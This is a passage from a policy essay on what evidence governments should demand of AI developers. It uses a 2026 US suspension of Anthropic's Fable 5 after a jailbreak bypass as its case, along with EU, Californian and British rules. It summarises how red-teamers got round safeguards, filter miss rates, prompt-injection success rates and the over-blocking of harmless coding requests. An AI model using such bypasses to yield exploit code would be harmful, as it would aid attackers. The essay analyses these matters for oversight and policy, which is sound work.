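The 100 hazards were an assumption that spared engineers from adding up every hazard on the aircraft, and the FAA adopted the resulting figure in 1982. Early nuclear regulation relied even less on calculation. The NRC did not systematically calculate accident probabilities until 1975, according to an account by the agency that the University of Idaho reproduces in its teaching material. It had based many of its earlier rules on experience, test results and expert judgement.

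This history is a good argument against postponing AI standards until the data are complete. Engineers can design to a rough target, and critics can correct it. But neither aviation nor nuclear power relied on rough numbers alone. Both had other protections in place for the public when the estimates were wrong. The Concorde standard at first set no number for an individual catastrophic failure, because designers already had to ensure that no single failure could cause a catastrophe. Early nuclear rules likewise relied on wide engineering margins and several layers of defence.

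The older fields could also improve their estimates because their products changed slowly. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a fault found in one year usually still matters in the next. Records of one AI model's mistakes may be out of date before there are enough to analyse. The wholesaler would do better to track measures that still apply when the model changes, such as how many customer records it loses each year and how long staff take to restore them.

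## What evidence do governments ask AI developers for?

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the bypass and government researchers had tested the filter. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the United States had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

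Laws in the European Union and California set out in advance what developers must show. In the Fable case, officials decided what evidence they wanted when the model was already on sale, and published no standard for it to meet.

### Eighteen days without Fable

Fable is the version of Mythos with stronger safeguards, meant for general use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order to suspend access arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon without details of the government's concern. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

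According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found prompts that made Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the bypass gave an attacker no uplift. Anthropic showed the findings to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. According to Ma's *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (2026), she concluded that the researchers had asked only for the kind of help that defenders need.

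Officials described something much worse. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Testers could decide between the two accounts by giving the same tasks to Fable with the bypass, to Mythos, and to the best models already on sale. Anthropic published its results for the models already on sale, but two weeks after the order CNAS still described the severity of the bypass as contested.

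The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic responded. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had given no details and had asked the company to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes, and that it had never refused to fix anything. A developer's response is relevant evidence because a regulator could reasonably tolerate a weaker filter if the developer repairs it within hours.

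The order gave yet another reason. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that his letter cited a rule about military intelligence users from particular countries, yet restricted every foreign national. The letter also did not explain which military uses the models made possible. The essay calls it doubtful that answering a prompt counts as an export, since the user never receives the model's weights. In July, the official in charge of export controls told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

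### What the 99% covers

Anthropic reports that its new filter blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. This figure does not measure how well Fable resists other techniques, or an attacker who changes this one until it works.

The announcement does not give the number of tests. By the rule of three, Anthropic would need about 300 tests without a failure to support the figure, and more if any failed. Even with a true miss rate of 1%, the safeguard would not stop someone who could try hundreds of times. Anthropic adds that the model's answers in the few cases that get through may be too vague to help an attacker. That could make the remaining failures harmless, but the claim needs its own evidence.

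The 99% figure is weak evidence of safety whether Anthropic or the officials are right about the bypass. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own tests, so a person using Amazon's technique loses very little unless Opus refuses. If Anthropic is right, there was almost no harm for the new filter to prevent. If the officials are right, the filter closes one route to dangerous abilities, but we still don't know how many others exist.

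Other tests provide more evidence about other routes. Before the release, government bodies, private companies and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal bypass. After the redeployment, the random search described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also found none. However, according to Anthropic's own report on the model, which CNAS cites, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a bypass for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

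Anthropic acknowledges that the filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The company does not give a false alarm rate, so nobody outside it can tell whether the change was worthwhile.

Government testing is the most independent evidence in the case, but the public knows about it mainly from Anthropic. The company reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI meant the old safeguards too, its verdict does not explain why the department restricted the model on 12 June and released it on 30 June.

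Lutnick's announcement included no test result. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, and adds that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three commitments from Lutnick's letter, all of which concern Anthropic's future conduct and none of which sets a miss rate. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department may reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

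### Was the order political?

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, sees the order as selective action against a company the administration disliked. It points out that GPT-5.5 responded to the same technique but faced no similar controls. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the two sides were still in court in June.

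The evidence of a political motive is circumstantial. Sobhan reports that OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted. The government may therefore have treated the two companies differently because they responded differently to its requests. According to CEPA, the White House called the ban a last resort.

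Published criteria would make the charge of favouritism much easier to test, because outsiders could check whether a rival with the same weakness was treated the same way. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order under which developers may voluntarily show the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The R Street Institute notes that the order ruled out compulsory licensing. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, argues that the government runs a licensing system while denying it, and that officials are apparently making up the rules as they go.

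Unpredictable government action can also leave governments with less evidence. Ma reports that after the order, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, told his followers that AI companies might keep more models to themselves and become less willing to discuss vulnerabilities with the government. An outside tester might also hesitate to report a minor bypass if doing so could cause customers to lose access to a product.

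### A shared scale for bypasses

Anthropic argued that if every narrow bypass justified a recall, no developer could release a new model. This argument is sound, since the UK's AI Security Institute has found universal bypasses in every system it has tested, but it does not follow that a government should ignore bypasses. The two sides had no agreed way to rate how serious this bypass was, so Anthropic proposed the severity scale it drafted in July with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

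By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score zero on that scale because other models could do the same work, but the officials would put it near the top for the ability it gives. Using the scale would have led both sides to the same experiment, though it would not have settled the dispute.

A scale that compares each bypass with existing tools can understate the danger as those tools improve. If bypassing each new model's safeguards gives an attacker only slightly more ability than the previous model did, every bypass receives a low score, even though the attacker's abilities grow substantially over several years. Tom's Hardware notes that a similar scale from the Frontier Model Forum, founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, also has a moving baseline. A government could correct for this by recording the absolute level of ability as well as the gain.

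Scoring a bypass also does not determine how to respond to it. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a permanent process for receiving reports, reproducing each bypass, testing it on other companies' models and choosing a proportionate response. The options range from a repair to identity checks on users to cutting off public access. CNAS's own rating also considers whether a bypass works only in a single exchange or throughout a long agent task, which the Anthropic draft does not score separately.

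### Duties in law and promises outside it

As of December 2026, the main regimes differ in how far they bind developers and in who judges the evidence.

| Regime | Binding? | Evidence from the developer | Who decides whether it is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Yes | Evaluations, adversarial tests, and an assessment of serious risks | The European Commission |
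| EU code of practice, safety chapter | No, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act | A report justifying why the model's risks are acceptable | The developer first, then the Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | A published safety framework and a report on each new model | Mostly the developer, by its own thresholds |
| White House accord | No | Outside audits, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 | Not yet settled |
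| US export controls | Yes, once the Commerce Department imposes them | No published list | The Commerce Department |
| Britain | No general duty before release | Whatever developers agree to share | The developer |

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, run and document adversarial tests, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. The duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

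The Act sets no limit on how often a safeguard may fail. The safety chapter of the code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, describes how a developer should decide whether to go ahead with a model. The developer first defines levels of risk for each type of serious harm, mainly by what the model can do, and states which levels it will accept. It then tests the model and may go ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable, with a margin for uncertainty. Safeguards must withstand pressure from attackers, including jailbreaks.

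The developer sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model, which must explain why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that explanation untrue. This is close to a safety case, and it includes the withdrawal conditions that suppliers are most likely to leave out. The code also requires independent outside evaluation, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searched for a qualified evaluator and could not find one.

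If a European regulator had received Amazon's report about a signatory's model, the developer would have had to consider whether the bypass undermined its earlier justification and, if so, revise it. The Commission could have demanded documents, tested the model itself and, if necessary, ordered the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The Act gives the Commission powers as drastic as those the Commerce Department used, but ties them to a written justification that both sides already have. Its weakness is that each developer proposes its own acceptable level of risk, so two companies could release equally dangerous models on different grounds unless the Commission objects.

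California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they identify catastrophic risks, which thresholds they use, how they judge whether their safeguards are adequate, and how they use outside evaluators. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how much outsiders were involved. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

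SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable but sets no minimum for them, so a company could comply by publishing a lax threshold and meeting it. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that advertised a 99% block rate for one technique as if it applied to all techniques might break the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about a millionth of the $965 billion valuation that Bove reports for Anthropic, so loss of reputation is probably the stronger deterrent.

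METR (2025) wrote a sample framework for developers, based mainly on the EU chapter and partly on SB 53. METR warns that it does not believe the sample reduces risks to acceptable levels. A company could adopt such a framework, with all the expected headings, and still have safeguards that are too weak.

### The White House accord and three bills

The administration then moved towards explicit rules. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

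The companies will therefore choose their auditors about a month before they know the minimum standards. An auditor can begin by examining how a company works, but cannot certify that its controls meet the standards until those are finished. Checking internal controls also does not establish how well the safeguards work. An auditor may confirm that a company tests every model for bypasses, records the findings and has a named person approve the release, even if the company's filter fails one time in five.

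Members of Congress have put forward three stronger proposals, none of them law. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the newsletter Transformer explains that each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would demand evidence in different ways:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
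- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

### Britain's missing pieces

Britain has one of the most experienced government testing bodies in the world, but few rules for interpreting its findings. In November 2026, a parliamentary committee found that Britain had not defined acceptable risk from AI and lacked independent verification and safety evidence before release.

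These gaps make one another worse. The AI Security Institute can report that its experts needed seven hours to find a universal bypass, but without a definition of acceptable risk, nobody can say whether seven hours is long enough. If Parliament defined acceptable risk but left developers to measure it, the public would have to trust the developers' results. And if verification happened only after release, a dangerous model might already have caused harm.

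A Carnegie report of the same month applied the phrase "trust but verify" to AI. To verify a developer's claim about a safeguard, an outsider needs the claim stated so that a test could disprove it, access to the deployed system, and freedom to publish unfavorable results. Much current testing lacks at least one of these. Kumari finds in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much testing still takes place inside the companies that develop the models.

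### How much evidence before a government acts?

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may impose rules that do not work, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may happen first.

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 proposal by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and other academics, recommends that governments invest in understanding AI's risks and plan in advance which policies should follow from which findings, such as a dangerous ability or a demonstrated harm. People who disagree about how likely a finding is may still agree on how to respond to it. Such a plan would have helped in June, when officials and Anthropic were arguing about the facts and the remedy at the same time.

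Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of evidence can systematically hide certain risks. Diffuse or unprecedented harms produce much less evidence than harms that are easy to measure or have happened before. AI companies also control much of the information and can choose what to release. Casper and colleagues compare the demand for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s, which called for further research to delay regulation. They argue that the first rules should make companies produce evidence, and list 15 goals for such rules.

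The two groups agree on more than their titles suggest. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Bommasani and colleagues also argue that policy should generate evidence as well as use it. They favour incentives for evaluations before release, more disclosure of safety practices, monitoring of harm after release, and legal protection for independent researchers. Both groups would probably support most of what SB 53 requires. They still disagree about costly restrictions while the evidence is thin.

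The Fable order can be treated as a decision of that kind. Continuing a ban for another day is worthwhile if:

chance that the bypass is dangerous × daily chance of an attack if it is × loss from the attack > daily cost of the ban

Suppose the ban costs users and the developer $20 million a day, and a dangerous bypass would create a 1% chance each day of an attack that causes $10 billion in damage. The expected loss from a dangerous bypass is then $100 million a day, so the ban is worthwhile as long as officials think the chance that the bypass is dangerous is above 20%. These figures are invented, but they show why Casper and colleagues object to demands for proof, since the ban can be justified even when officials think the bypass is probably safe. The example also supports Bommasani and colleagues, because without a comparison with other models, nobody could say whether the chance was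 2% or 90%.

Anthropic had first compared the model with GPT-5.5 on the day of the order. Officials had good reason not to rely on the company's own test, but they could have repeated it quickly. The case for banning a model on weak evidence is therefore strongest in the first days, and it weakens if the government does not use that time to gather more evidence. The ban also did unusual harm because Mythos helped people defend computer systems. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that its removal weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. The government let selected US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June, four days before it released Fable.

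### Who must prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who must prove their case. Suppose a law forbids releasing a model if its safeguards fail on more than one dangerous request in 10,000, and testers have run 1,000 such requests without a failure. By the rule of three, the true miss rate could be as high as one in 333. If the developer must prove that the model meets the limit, it cannot release the model. But if the regulator must prove that the model exceeds the limit, the regulator has no failures to cite, and the developer can release the model.

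Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, puts the burden of proof on the developer. SB 53 puts most of it on the state, which must show that a company broke its own framework or misled the public. The EU regime divides it. The developer must justify its decision in writing but can release without the Commission's permission, so the Commission must act if it finds the justification inadequate.

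The Fable order shifted the burden of persuasion to Anthropic within one evening. Until 12 June, Anthropic could release its models unless the government objected. Afterwards, it needed a licence and had to persuade officials to lift that requirement without knowing what would persuade them. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is statutory, transparent and based on technical facts.

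Putting the burden on developers has drawbacks too. A small developer may not be able to afford the thousands of tests and the team of lawyers that a large company can. A regulator that is blamed for every disaster, but not for useful products that never appear, may also keep asking for more evidence. Putting the burden on the regulator creates a more basic problem, because the developer has the model, the records of its use and most of the people who understand it. A regulator can carry the burden fairly only if the law gives it access to all three.

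### Evaluators and the companies they assess

Outside evaluators are less independent if the company they evaluate selects and pays them. An evaluator who finds serious faults may lose the next contract, and a company can choose the evaluator it expects to be lenient. Even without lying, an evaluator may favor the company by running fewer difficult tests or describing a doubtful result generously.

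Strong evidence that payment matters comes from pollution control in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors randomly, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

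The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Measurements of chimney smoke are also easier to recheck than a search for jailbreaks, in which two honest teams may get different results. This makes independence more important for AI, because an evaluator who stops searching early is harder to catch. Under the White House accord, the companies hire the auditors themselves. Paying auditors from a common fund and having a public body assign them would copy the arrangement that worked in Gujarat.

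Evaluators depend on developers for more than money. They need access to unreleased models, which a developer can grant for four days or for four weeks. Government testers also depend on developers, since Anthropic has promised them computing power and technical staff to work alongside them. This help may improve the tests, but it also gives the company influence over how the testers work.

Gray Swan, which ran the prompt injection tests for Anthropic, shows how an evaluator can reduce these pressures, though not escape them. In November 2026 it launched a public tracker that compares models from many companies. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan pays for these public tests and controls the findings. It developed 12 new sets of tests with the chip company Nvidia, yet it reported that one of Nvidia's models was the most vulnerable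 to prompt injection. Attacks on that model succeeded within 15 attempts 94.3% of the time. An evaluator beholden to Nvidia would be tempted to leave out such a result, though one unflattering result does not prove that Gray Swan is independent.

### Secret questions and secret pass marks

Some secrecy makes tests better. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company keeps its test questions private so that they do not end up in developers' training data. It publishes its methods and results. Details of a working bypass should also stay secret until the developer has fixed it, because criminals can read public reports.

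In June, the public knew the government's decision but not the pass mark behind it. Letters of the type Lutnick sent are confidential by design, and outsiders could read his only because Bloomberg published it four days later, as the Harvard Law Review essay recounts. Even Anthropic, which had the letter from the start, did not know what result would allow it to sell its models again. A company in that position will tend to block anything that might worry an official, and Anthropic's new filter did block more harmless coding work than before.

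Officials might object that companies would aim for a published pass mark and do no more. This is a danger if companies also know the test questions, because they can then train a model to handle those and little else. If the questions stay secret and testers change them regularly, the easiest way to pass is usually to build a better safeguard. If officials have classified reasons to fear a particular ability, they could show the evidence to a judge or a cleared expert, who could confirm that it meets the published standard without disclosing the evidence.

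The wholesaler can make the same division with the company that supplies its AI judge. It keeps the 20 requests it plants each month secret, so the supplier cannot prepare the judge for them. It states in the contract that five misses will suspend the agent's power to edit and delete records, so the supplier knows from the start what the judge has to achieve.
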